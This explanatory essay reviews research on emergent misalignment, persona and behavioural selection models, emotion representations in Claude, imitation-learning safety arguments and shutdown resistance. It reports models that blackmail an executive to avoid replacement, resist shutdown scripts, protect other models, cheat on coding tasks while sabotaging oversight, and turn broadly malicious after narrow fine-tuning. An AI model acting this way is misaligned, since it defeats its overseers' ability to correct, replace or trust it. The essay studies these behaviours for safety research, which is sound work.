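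Another possibility is that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes an account of this type. If this were the main cause, models without safety training should be much less affected. Betley and colleagues tested this with a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After fine-tuning, it answered everything with code, so they put their questions inside a small web program for it to complete. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. The researchers advise caution about the exact rate because some answers were ambiguous. For example, one answer was insecure code that makes a web page display "join my cult", which could also be read as a strange wish.

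Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran a similar check at OpenAI. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on bad advice. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. So the effect does not depend on fine-tuning undoing safety training.

### A feature for villains

Wang and colleagues also looked for the change inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activity in one layer of a model as a sum of a few *features* from a fixed set, in this case 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in that activity. They trained the autoencoder on pre-training text because they expected the important concepts to have formed during pre-training.

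They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on 44 test questions. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they *steered* the model, adding a multiple of a feature's direction v to the activity h:

$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. Ten features stood out because strengthening them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The researchers named the most influential one "toxic persona". According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. So training on bad car maintenance advice had strengthened a feature that the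 model already used when reading such quotations.

Training on only about 200 harmless examples also completely suppressed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. This suggests the model had not lost its knowledge of how to behave well, since restoring that knowledge would probably have taken more examples.

Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at these and found that reactivating several of them made misaligned models behave well again. But weakening many of the same features in the original model did little to make it misaligned. The results give the erosion account some support, provided that account covers loss of the model's habit of acting as a helpful assistant and not just loss of its safety training.

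Steering shows that a direction affects behaviour, but people chose the name "persona" by reading the text that activates the feature. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It instead uses the similarity of the base model's representations to judge whether the generalisation would be surprising.

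In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity that test questions produced in a model before any narrow fine-tuning. From this activity, they could predict how well aligned the model's answers to different questions would be afterwards. Much of the connection, whether or not we call it a persona, therefore seems to exist before the model is trained on insecure code.

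### Why the model doesn't learn only the narrow behaviour

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and leave everything else alone, with the same loss. A small example with invented numbers shows why gradient descent may not find that solution. Let g be a general tendency to do harm and n a tendency that affects only code, both starting at 0. The tendency to write flawed code is 2g + n, and the tendency to give harmful answers to other questions is 2g. Training tries to bring the first to 1 and ignores the second:

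$$L(g,n)=\tfrac12(2g+n-1)^2$$

The loss is always twice as steep in g as in n, so g changes twice as much. Training ends at g = 0.4 and n = 0.2. The tendency to write flawed code is then 1, as intended, but the tendency to give harmful answers elsewhere has risen from 0 to 0.8. The narrow solution, g = 0 and n = 1, has the same loss but requires changing the parameters more than twice as much (1 instead of 0.45).

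The 2 represents how strongly earlier training connected the general tendency to what the model writes. If it were 0.5, the tendency to give harmful answers elsewhere would rise to only 0.2. As in the shared-weight example, the spillover depends on connections that existed before fine-tuning.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* cites researchers who argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule for one dataset, looking for runs that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples. Such narrow solutions may still be reachable, but the failed search suggests that developers won't come across them by chance.

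The reinforcement learning experiments of Wang and colleagues at OpenAI are more persuasive. In most earlier studies, the bad answers came from a model that researchers had told to answer badly, so the student might have picked up that model's disposition from its text, as in subliminal learning. Wang and colleagues had o3-mini write its own answers, and a grader rewarded incorrect ones with a single number, so there was no other model's text to copy. Models still became broadly misaligned in many of the domains the researchers tried. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

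The original o3-mini's written reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT, whereas the reasoning of models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes described the model as having a "bad boy" persona or as "AntiGPT".

### Weak and uneven effects

Training a model on bad behaviour does not always cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found none in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, although these models became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers written by people, rather than generated by a model, produced broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Since most demonstrations of the effect use at least partly synthetic data, it's unclear how often ordinary fine-tuning would cause it.

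The way misalignment is measured adds to the uncertainty. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies use few questions and that the reported rate of misalignment changes with the questions, the judge and the cut-off score. Answers usually count as misaligned if they score below 30 out of 100 for alignment, though an answer that scores 29 may differ little from one that scores 31. A model that has only become less capable can also look misaligned.

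Researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They left out test items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, and for 12 of the datasets they also trained a model on the same prompts with good answers. Those comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general explains the effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed.

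Different narrow behaviours probably have different associations. If fine-tuning only turned up a single "evil" setting, we would expect the results to be more similar. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and the BERT runs showed how much two runs can differ. But Wang and colleagues also noticed that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful things.

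### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose a general account of such results. In their view a language model is like an author who can write many characters, and the Assistant that users talk to is one of them. *The Persona Selection Model* makes four claims:

1. Pre-training gives the model a probability distribution over personas, which include real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
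2. Post-training, the later training that produces an assistant, works like evidence about which persona the Assistant is. Each example makes personas that would have given that answer more probable.
3. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift which version of the Assistant appears.
4. To predict what the AI system will do, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 90% chance of being a careful helper, a 9% chance of being a careless one and a 1% chance of being a malicious one. A careful helper gives a flawed answer to an ordinary coding request 5% of the time, a careless one 30% of the time and a malicious one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 11% after one flawed answer and to 96% after five.

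If the user asks for insecure code, all three personas might supply it with a probability of 0.9. The probabilities of the personas themselves then stay at 90%, 9% and 1%, however many examples there are. The persona selection model thus explains why the model trained on insecure code that users had requested did not become misaligned.

If fine-tuning followed this calculation exactly, 6,000 examples would make the malicious persona practically certain. But GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to most of the unrelated questions. Perhaps the persona it learned is more specific, such as a saboteur who is usually civil, or perhaps fine-tuning only loosely resembles Bayesian updating. Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian view, in which fine-tuning only updates probabilities, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

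Other cited experiments have less to do with malice. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as though it were the 19th century. For example, one answer was that the United States had 38 states. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about states, but someone who uses those bird names is more likely to have been writing when that was true.

A behaviour can even spread to text that post-training doesn't score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training scored the Assistant's replies, but Marks and colleagues had the model continue a message written in the user's voice. In the message, a coin flip decides between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water supply, and the text stops just before the result. The model wrote "heads", which led to the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it systematically favoured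 the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model was typically close to even.

This result could mean that the Assistant's preferences leak into other characters, or that the model as a whole has acquired preferences. Marks and colleagues leave open how completely personas explain an AI system's behaviour. They describe a range of views, from the view that the model has alien goals and only plays the Assistant to the view that it works like a neutral simulator with no goals of its own.

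A weakness of the persona account is that it can explain many results after the fact, because there are so many possible personas. Insecure code might come from a malicious, subversive or sarcastic persona, and each would behave differently. Making a prediction requires measuring which traits a model associates with the narrow behaviour before fine-tuning it. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be possible.

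### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead use the effects of behaviour to explain which internal patterns of computation gain influence during training. In their behavioural selection model (2025), a pattern that leads to rewarded actions becomes stronger, whether or not it resembles a character from the training text.

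Suppose a model is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests. One pattern in the model might steer it toward writing working code, another toward passing tests, and a third toward looking obedient so that it isn't modified later. If all three produce code that passes the same tests, the reward strengthens them equally, although they would produce different behaviour once there were no tests. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat several kinds of motivation as compatible with the same training, including seeking reward, scheming for later influence, and a mix of smaller drives that together perform well.

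A simple formula (an illustration, not theirs) shows how this relates to personas. Let each pattern's influence grow exponentially with its reward R and the amount of training k:

$$w_i(k)\propto w_i(0)\,e^{kR_i}$$

Suppose a helpful persona starts with 99% of the influence and receives a reward of 0.9, while a pattern geared only to passing tests starts with 1% and receives 1.0. The persona still has about 93% of the influence at k = 20, but less than half a per cent at k = 100. If both had received the same reward, their shares would have stayed at 99% and 1% however long training continued.

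The persona selection model mainly describes the starting shares, while the behavioural selection model mainly describes how rewards change them. Their predictions are fairly similar for short fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, where the starting shares still matter a great deal. For an unscored behaviour, the persona model predicts what the best-fitting character would do, while the behavioural model predicts what the strongest patterns would do in the new situation, and those patterns may not belong to any character.

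The disagreement should therefore be greatest after long reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that training can create goal-directed behaviour without personas, since game-playing networks have reached superhuman strength in Go from random starting parameters and without human examples. They expect larger-scale post-training to provide more opportunities for this. But they also argue that reusing a persona is a simple way for a language model to fit post-training data, and their impression is that personas predicted behaviour no worse in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. That impression is informal and comes from people who work with one company's models.

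The models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks also deceived people and sabotaged oversight, but they showed no broader malice. These results don't establish whether the models adopted a dishonest persona. Such a persona would produce both behaviours, but both could also help a pattern that gains influence by cheating. The lack of broader malice counts only against a simple version of the persona model, in which every persona that cheats is also malicious in other ways.

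Earlier training can shape unscored behaviour even in systems not trained on text. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then in many cases trained them again with a different object. After the second stage, agents still favoured the features of the first object, even when those features were no longer part of the goal.

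The researchers also gave agents a choice between two objects, which neither stage had rewarded. They assigned each object a score, and in about 90% of held-out pairs, the difference in scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. So preferences that the objective left open were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young could predict many of these preferences by simulating how a few hidden quantities would change as training rewarded the behaviour those quantities caused. Their agents are much simpler than language models, but this process is close to the one the behavioural selection model describes.

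### Associations in text and traits in people

A model may learn associations from text that don't hold among the people who wrote it. Most people who write insecure code are presumably careless or inexperienced, and hardly any want AI to enslave humanity. A real saboteur would also have good reason to hide their intentions. The fine-tuned GPT-4o talks more like a film villain, which fits the finding that its "toxic persona" feature activates on quotations from such characters.

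Some associations come from characters who aren't human. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing a secret goal, the model went on to write that its goal was making paperclips. They consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this. An AI that sacrifices humanity to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the people who wrote about it did not share its goal.

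We should therefore expect an unscored trait to arise this way only if we have reason to think that earlier training connected it to something in the fine-tuning data. It isn't enough that the people who wrote that data had the trait. Programmers who write insecure code also get hungry and walk to work, but text rarely connects either fact with security flaws. A persona can also include traits that the model's outputs can't produce. For example, Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending machine business, promised to deliver products in person and told the customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

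## Which human traits to expect in a model trained on human text

A model that claims to be wearing a navy blue blazer is obviously wrong, but it is harder to tell whether a model that writes angrily or kindly has the trait, because it can write anything an angry or kind person would. Yudkowsky and Soares think such writing is very little reason to believe that the model is angry or kind. Other researchers argue that a good imitator of people would be no more likely than people are to take over the world. The two positions are compatible, because the first is about what produces the model's outputs and the second is about the outputs themselves.

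### The actress and the drunks

The actress who learns to predict drunks can't get by with an impression of a typical one. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to match a language model, which uses all the available context to predict particular words by particular people. Their argument has three steps:

1. Predicting many different people takes different machinery from being one of them.
2. If a predicted state took over the predictor, its predictions would get worse, so training would work against this.
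3. Acting out a prediction doesn't give the predictor the state it predicted.

As an example of the second step, they consider a model trained on people's accounts of psychedelic drugs. If the model's own processing became similarly distorted, it might expect an English speaker to continue in Chinese, which would raise its loss. For the third step, they imagine asking the actress to behave as one of the drunks would, which she could do well while sober.

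The second step rules out drunkenness, but not a state that lasts only as long as it is useful. A model that became angry during Alice's sentence and was calm again when Carol spoke would do no worse on its training objective.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good prediction rarely works by acting out the thing predicted, because a predictor has to allow for several possible outcomes. Suppose Alice, when angry, shouts 60% of the time, leaves the room 30% of the time and laughs 10% of the time. A predictor that gives exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.90. A predictor that becomes angry itself, ends up shouting, and so puts 98% on shouting and 1% on each alternative has an expected loss of 1.85. They add that even where simulation is the best method, it doesn't usually turn the predictor into the thing it predicts.

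A predictor could also run many simulations and average them, so the argument doesn't settle how models predict anger. But it suggests looking inside a model for a representation of anger that the model uses for whoever is speaking and that fades when the speaker changes.

### Emotion representations in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded its internal activity on them. For each emotion e, they took the average activity on its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions:

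$$v_e=\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar h_k$$

They also removed the main directions in which activity varied on unemotional text. This gave them one *emotion vector* per word.

The emotion vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. Changing only the dose in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" changed the activity along them.

Activity along the vectors mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the next few words. The model had one set of directions for the speaker's emotions and another, nearly unrelated set for the other person's. Neither set was specific to the Assistant, since the researchers got very similar vectors from dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no persistent activity that amounted to the Assistant's mood, though the model can track a character's feelings by attending to earlier positions in the text.

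So far, this is consistent with the actress argument. An actress who got drunk while studying Alice would still be drunk when Carol came in, and Claude showed no such carryover.

But the vectors also affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The researchers then added an emotion vector to the model's activity while it read about some of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about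 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added.

The researchers also used a test in which an AI system at a fictional company learns from emails that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of attempts. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail substantially more common, and adding "calm" made it much rarer. When they strongly suppressed "calm", the model often told the entire company about the affair without first giving the executive a chance to give in.

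Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of these results. Desperate characters in stories do desperate things, so a model that predicts such a character and acts on the prediction will blackmail people more often. It would send the same emails whether or not it felt anything. Its emotion representations therefore matter for forecasting its behaviour, even if the actress argument is right about its feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term *functional emotions* and say that these don't imply any subjective experience.

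The experiment is less informative about what else may be inside the model. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that something unknown and not very human lies behind the human-like behaviour. A search that starts from 171 English emotion words can find counterparts of human emotions, but it would miss a state that people have no word for.

### Whether prediction requires the emotion

Similar representations exist in much smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested nine models from five families, ranging from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, and found that adding emotion vectors changed the output at every size. The smallest is presumably the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI trained only to predict text. If so, a model can have these representations without being trained to be a sympathetic assistant. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found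 that the directions for emotions were consistent across layers, datasets and languages. Even in Hindi, the weakest language, steering shifted the measured emotion by about 50% on average.

Detecting an emotion in a model's activity is much easier than showing that it affects the model's behaviour. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property off the activity. A probe may detect sadness very accurately even though changing the activity along the same direction (*steering*) doesn't make the text sadder, so the steering results are stronger evidence of an effect than detection alone.

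Even steering mostly shows that a representation influences what the model writes, which is expected of any representation that helps it predict sad text. The preference and blackmail experiments show more, because in them the representation changed a decision. At least one large model therefore develops some working counterpart of emotion, in the limited sense that this counterpart affects choices roughly as the emotion would in a person.

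None of this shows that predicting emotions *requires* such a counterpart. Researchers could test whether it does by removing the representation, measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting emotional text, and checking whether further training restores the predictions without restoring the representation. We also can't learn much about how human emotions work from a resemblance in function. Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether we can learn anything about the computations in biological brains from the model's computations.

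A model can represent two human states and use only one of them in its own character. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models represent hunger and physical soreness as well as emotions, and say their method could extract many concepts besides emotions. They find emotions notable because of how much the model uses them when it acts as the Assistant. Claude often expresses concern or enthusiasm, but it rarely says it is hungry outside of roleplay.

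### Why people became friends

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that, even if predicting kind people doesn't make a model kind, training on human conversation might recreate the pressures that made people kind. They discuss this in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their explanation with the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, and all the instructions natural selection produced for building a person had to fit in that space. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. They argue that genes that build a genuine friend are a simple way of getting someone who looks like one. They explain honesty similarly. People had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe, and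 a few genes can't encode a complete guide to lying.

Gradient descent has much more storage to work with. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times the size of the genome. Suppose being honest without exception scores 0.95 in some environment, and being honest except in a thousand particular situations scores 1.00. A learner with little capacity has to use the simple rule, but one with plenty can also learn the exceptions.

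Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that evolution itself would produce the same result twice. They point out that most animals aren't like us in this respect, and that lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a model with room for exceptions will learn them. In the experiments on insecure code, the models changed broadly, even though a narrow change would have fitted the data. The emotion vectors also work across many contexts, rather than each conversation having its own separate pattern. Gradient descent evidently finds general solutions when earlier training has made them easy to reach. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for some bias towards simplicity, and they call it a "wild guess" that 2024 models are huge collections of fairly shallow patterns.

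Still, a model can have a general representation of honesty without being honest, and a general tendency towards malice appeared after training on insecure code. The comparison with evolution works best against the inference that a model must be kind, or must fear death, because the people it learned from evolved that way.

### Would an imitator seize power?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore imitate people badly in both respects. Cohen and Hutter stress that training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe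 has to explain in detail how training would fail to achieve this.

This looks like an inference from one human trait to another, but it concerns *scored behaviour*. Seizing control consists of actions, and imitation training compares the model's actions with a person's. If P(s) is how often situation s occurs in training, the imitator's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

$$\sum_s P(s)\sum_a H(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{H(a\mid s)}{M(a\mid s)}$$

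where H and M are the probabilities that the human and the model take action a. Nothing in the formula refers to motives. Whether an imitator refrains from seizing power because it cares about people or because it predicts that a person would refrain makes no difference to the loss, so the actress argument is no objection to this one.

The strongest reply is that errors don't affect the loss in situations where P(s) is zero. Suppose that in a situation where someone could take over the world, a person would decline with probability 0.99 and the model with probability 0.01. The inner sum is then about 4.5. If one training case in a thousand were like this, the model's average loss would rise by 0.0045, and training might well correct the error. But nobody has ever had such an opportunity, so P(s) is zero and the error adds nothing to the loss.

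We also can't tell from the human record whether people haven't taken over because they lacked the wish or because they lacked the means. Some rulers have taken about as much power as they could get. An AI system might also be in a position that no person has been in, for example running as a million copies that could work together.

The reply weakens the second half of the argument less. People have written a great deal about whether they want humanity to survive, so a model trained on their writing has relevant data on that question, even if it has none on ruling the world. A faithful imitator would also share human limitations, because designing weapons far beyond anyone's ability would be poor imitation.

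Cohen and Hutter answer six more specific arguments, one of which is that taking control would be a means to better predictions. Good prediction may require some part of the model to decide what to think about. If that part pursues accuracy, it could predict better by taking over the world's computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. A model of the consequences that covers only that computation fits everything that has happened so far and is simpler than one that includes the outside world, so the part would have no reason to attempt a takeover. This argument relies on inductive bias, so it is only as strong as our knowledge of what counts as simple in training.

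An imitator could deal with unfamiliar situations by asking for help. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) consider an imitator that can hand a decision back to the person it imitates. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting instead can be bounded from above. The imitator needs to ask less and less often as it learns.

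Current language models don't work this way, and developers also train them with rewards. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, show that a common safeguard, lowering the reward as the model departs further from a purely predictive one, doesn't reliably prevent undesired behaviour. In an invented example, the predictive model takes some action 1% of the time and the reward-trained model always takes it. The departure is then the natural log of 100, or about 4.6. At 0.1 per unit, the penalty is 0.46, so the model still gains by taking the action if it raises the reward by 1. The argument that imitators are safe therefore doesn't carry over to a model just because it started as one.

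### Generated faces have noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is more optimistic and compares human values to faces. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could make the best possible future an endless repetition of one perfect moment. Grace answers that one could call faces fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose no longer looks human. Yet image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She suggests that the worry about missing values comes from imagining someone writing human values down from memory, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose.

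Her argument works well against the idea that a learned model will miss an important part of something complicated. But noses are in the photographs, so an image without one has a higher loss or is easier for the training process to reject. The generator learns nothing about smelling, and the faces it draws have no skulls behind them. If a model learns from text in which people are loyal, we can expect loyalty to appear in its writing for the same reason that noses appear in the pictures, but the model may not be loyal in any other way.

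Nate Soares replied to Grace that the image a model scores as most face-like doesn't look like a human face. He had in mind a system that searches for whatever gets the highest score. People instead generate faces by drawing typical examples from what the model has learned, and these look normal. His objection matters if someone gives a powerful system a learned model of human values to maximise, but it has much less force against a system that behaves as a typical person would.

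Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez raised a different problem in discussing Grace's argument. People can judge almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, so they can catch the failures and train them away. They are much worse at judging whether a plan will turn out well, so a model trained on their judgements might learn to produce plans that merely look good to them, and the training process could not distinguish these from plans that would turn out well.

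Erdil also thought rare errors would matter more outside of image generation. If one face in a million is grotesque, someone deletes it. If a system makes a million decisions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

Grace can reply that developers could reduce the error rate, and that people are also imperfect. But we can't determine how low the rate has to be from the faces, because they only show fidelity in typical cases.

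### Kindness gets no exemption

In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, another part of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list traits that people take for granted in each other, including love, a sense of humour, anger at being shoved, and nostalgia for the music of one's youth. They say an AI won't necessarily have any of these. They also apply the actress argument to kindness, and think a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would give a moving performance that "wouldn't be real".

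Someone who expects a model to want power because people do should, on that evidence alone, also expect it to be kind. The same standard applies to doubts, so anyone who dismisses the model's kindness as mere prediction should be equally ready to dismiss its fear of death. Leaving a trait out of the objective weakens the inference from people to models in both cases, and any difference in what we expect has to come from something else about the trait.

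Three such differences are how much text describes the trait, whether having it would help the model predict text, and whether later training rewards it:

| Trait | Described in text | Would having it help prediction? | Do later rewards favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Constantly | No, the writer's hunger is what matters | No |
| Fear of death | Constantly | Probably not, beyond representing it | Only if avoiding interruption earns more |
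| Wish for power | Often | Probably not, beyond representing it | Only if extra access or resources earn more |
| Kindness | Often | Probably not, beyond representing it | Yes, for replies that seem kind |
| Loyalty | Often | Probably not, beyond representing it | Yes, for following instructions during training |

Hunger is the clearest example of a trait that a model trained on human text should be expected to imitate but not share. If someone gave a language model an internal signal for its own low battery, training on novels would teach the model to ignore it, because the signal wouldn't help predict when a character will ask for dinner. The model would still write "I'm hungry" where a person in the character's position would probably say so.

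These traits differ very little in the middle column, because a model can predict people who have a trait just by representing it. They differ more in the last column, which gives more reason to expect kindness and loyalty. Developers directly reward helpful and considerate replies, while nobody tries to reward a wish for power. But those rewards depend on how a reply looks to the person or program grading it. A considerate model and one that has learned which replies graders find considerate may get the same reward, yet behave differently when nobody is grading them.

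Rewarding a model for completing long, difficult tasks could also indirectly favour a wish for power. If getting administrator access makes a task easier and nobody penalises it, training reinforces that behaviour. As with the simulated bodies that learned to walk, the behaviour can arise because it was useful during training, even if the model inherited no ambition from humans.

### Walking

There is almost no reason to expect a model trained on human text to walk. It outputs text and has no legs to move. Text often describes walking, but a model can learn from those descriptions that someone who has crossed a moor will have wet boots without learning to control a leg, and learning to do so wouldn't improve the prediction. Later training rewards correct answers, working code and polite replies, and walking wouldn't help the model produce any of these.

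Training doesn't give the model a body either, so writing well doesn't change the probability that it can walk, as the Bayes calculation showed. Connecting the model to a robot raises that probability, as it did for GPT-4, but much of the ability to walk then comes from the robot, its controller and the examples in the prompt.

### Self-preservation

A text model connected to ordinary software can act to protect itself, for example by editing the script that would shut it down, copying a file or writing a threatening email. Its training text also contains many people who want to live and fictional computers that don't want to be switched off, so a persona could include self-preservation. In these respects, the trait is much more likely than walking.

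However, ordinary pre-training doesn't favour self-preservation, because nothing a model predicts affects whether anyone switches it off. Training with rewards can favour it. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for each task it completes, completes 90% of its tasks if left alone, and has 10% of its attempts interrupted. It succeeds 81% of the time if it accepts interruptions and 90% if it blocks them, so training would favour blocking. If nothing ever interrupts it during training, both policies get the same reward. If developers subtract 1 each time it blocks an interruption, blocking gets an average reward of 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, slightly less than the 0.81 for accepting.

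This route depends little on human-like fear, as philosophers have shown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off button. Under certain assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 2. If it does nothing, the button has a 50% chance of being pressed, so the expected value is 6. Tampering reduces that chance to 10% and raises the expected value to 9.2, so the agent tampers.

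One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered. If it also valued leaving the button alone at 5, doing nothing would be worth 11, so it wouldn't tamper. Thorstad makes a similar point about the argument that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. Self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes, so one has to know all of the agent's goals and how it weighs them.

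The best-known tests of whether models resist shutdown come from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose 2026 results Thorstad reports. They had thirteen models work through a list of mathematics problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they told the model that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of attempts.

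When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of resisting shutdown fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt specified that this applied even if the shutdown interfered with the current task. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave the instruction priority over all others.

These figures fit better with a model trying to finish its task than with one that fears death. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied the same setting in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* by reading the reasoning of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They concluded that it resisted because it mistakenly treated finishing the problems as its main goal, and the resistance vanished when they told it that complying with shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, resistance also disappeared when the team told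 three leading models that they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. If the models had feared for their existence, this news should have made them resist more, though it may also have made the request seem more legitimate.

Critics of the DeepMind interpretation doubt that ambiguous instructions fully explain why models resist shutdown. A model might also tend to resist because staying on is useful for many goals, even if a clear instruction overrides that tendency. The results can't exclude this, because they only show that any such tendency was weaker than the instructions. Trying to shut down a model that has no unfinished task, without telling it to comply, would help to separate the two explanations.

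Thorstad gives further reasons for caution, which are that this was one study of one task, that most of the stubborn resistance came from one of thirteen models, and that no one would have been harmed if the models had kept going. The last reason matters for his subject, existential risk, but a model can also have a tendency to preserve itself in harmless situations. All the models named here date from 2025, and newer ones may resist more or less than they did.

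Blackmail is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about whether to finish some mathematics problems. The effect of the emotion vectors suggests that associations learned from text contributed. If blackmail were only a calculated way to stay in operation, it is not obvious why calm would make it so much rarer. But calm might also make the model pursue any goal less aggressively. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. The final version's good behaviour there is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the situation was real.

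In April, Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that this could come from patterns in human data, since people protect their loved ones and sometimes strangers. They also mentioned a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". Keeping another system running wouldn't normally help a model finish its own task. If these models had no task-related reason to do it, the explanation that models in the shutdown tests were trying to finish their tasks would not cover this case.

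The suggestion about human data is still an untested guess. One way to test it would be to train otherwise similar models with and without stories about such loyalty. If the guess is right, the same text could also make a model more protective of people. The strength of each effect would depend on which characters the model associates with its own role and on what its later training rewarded.
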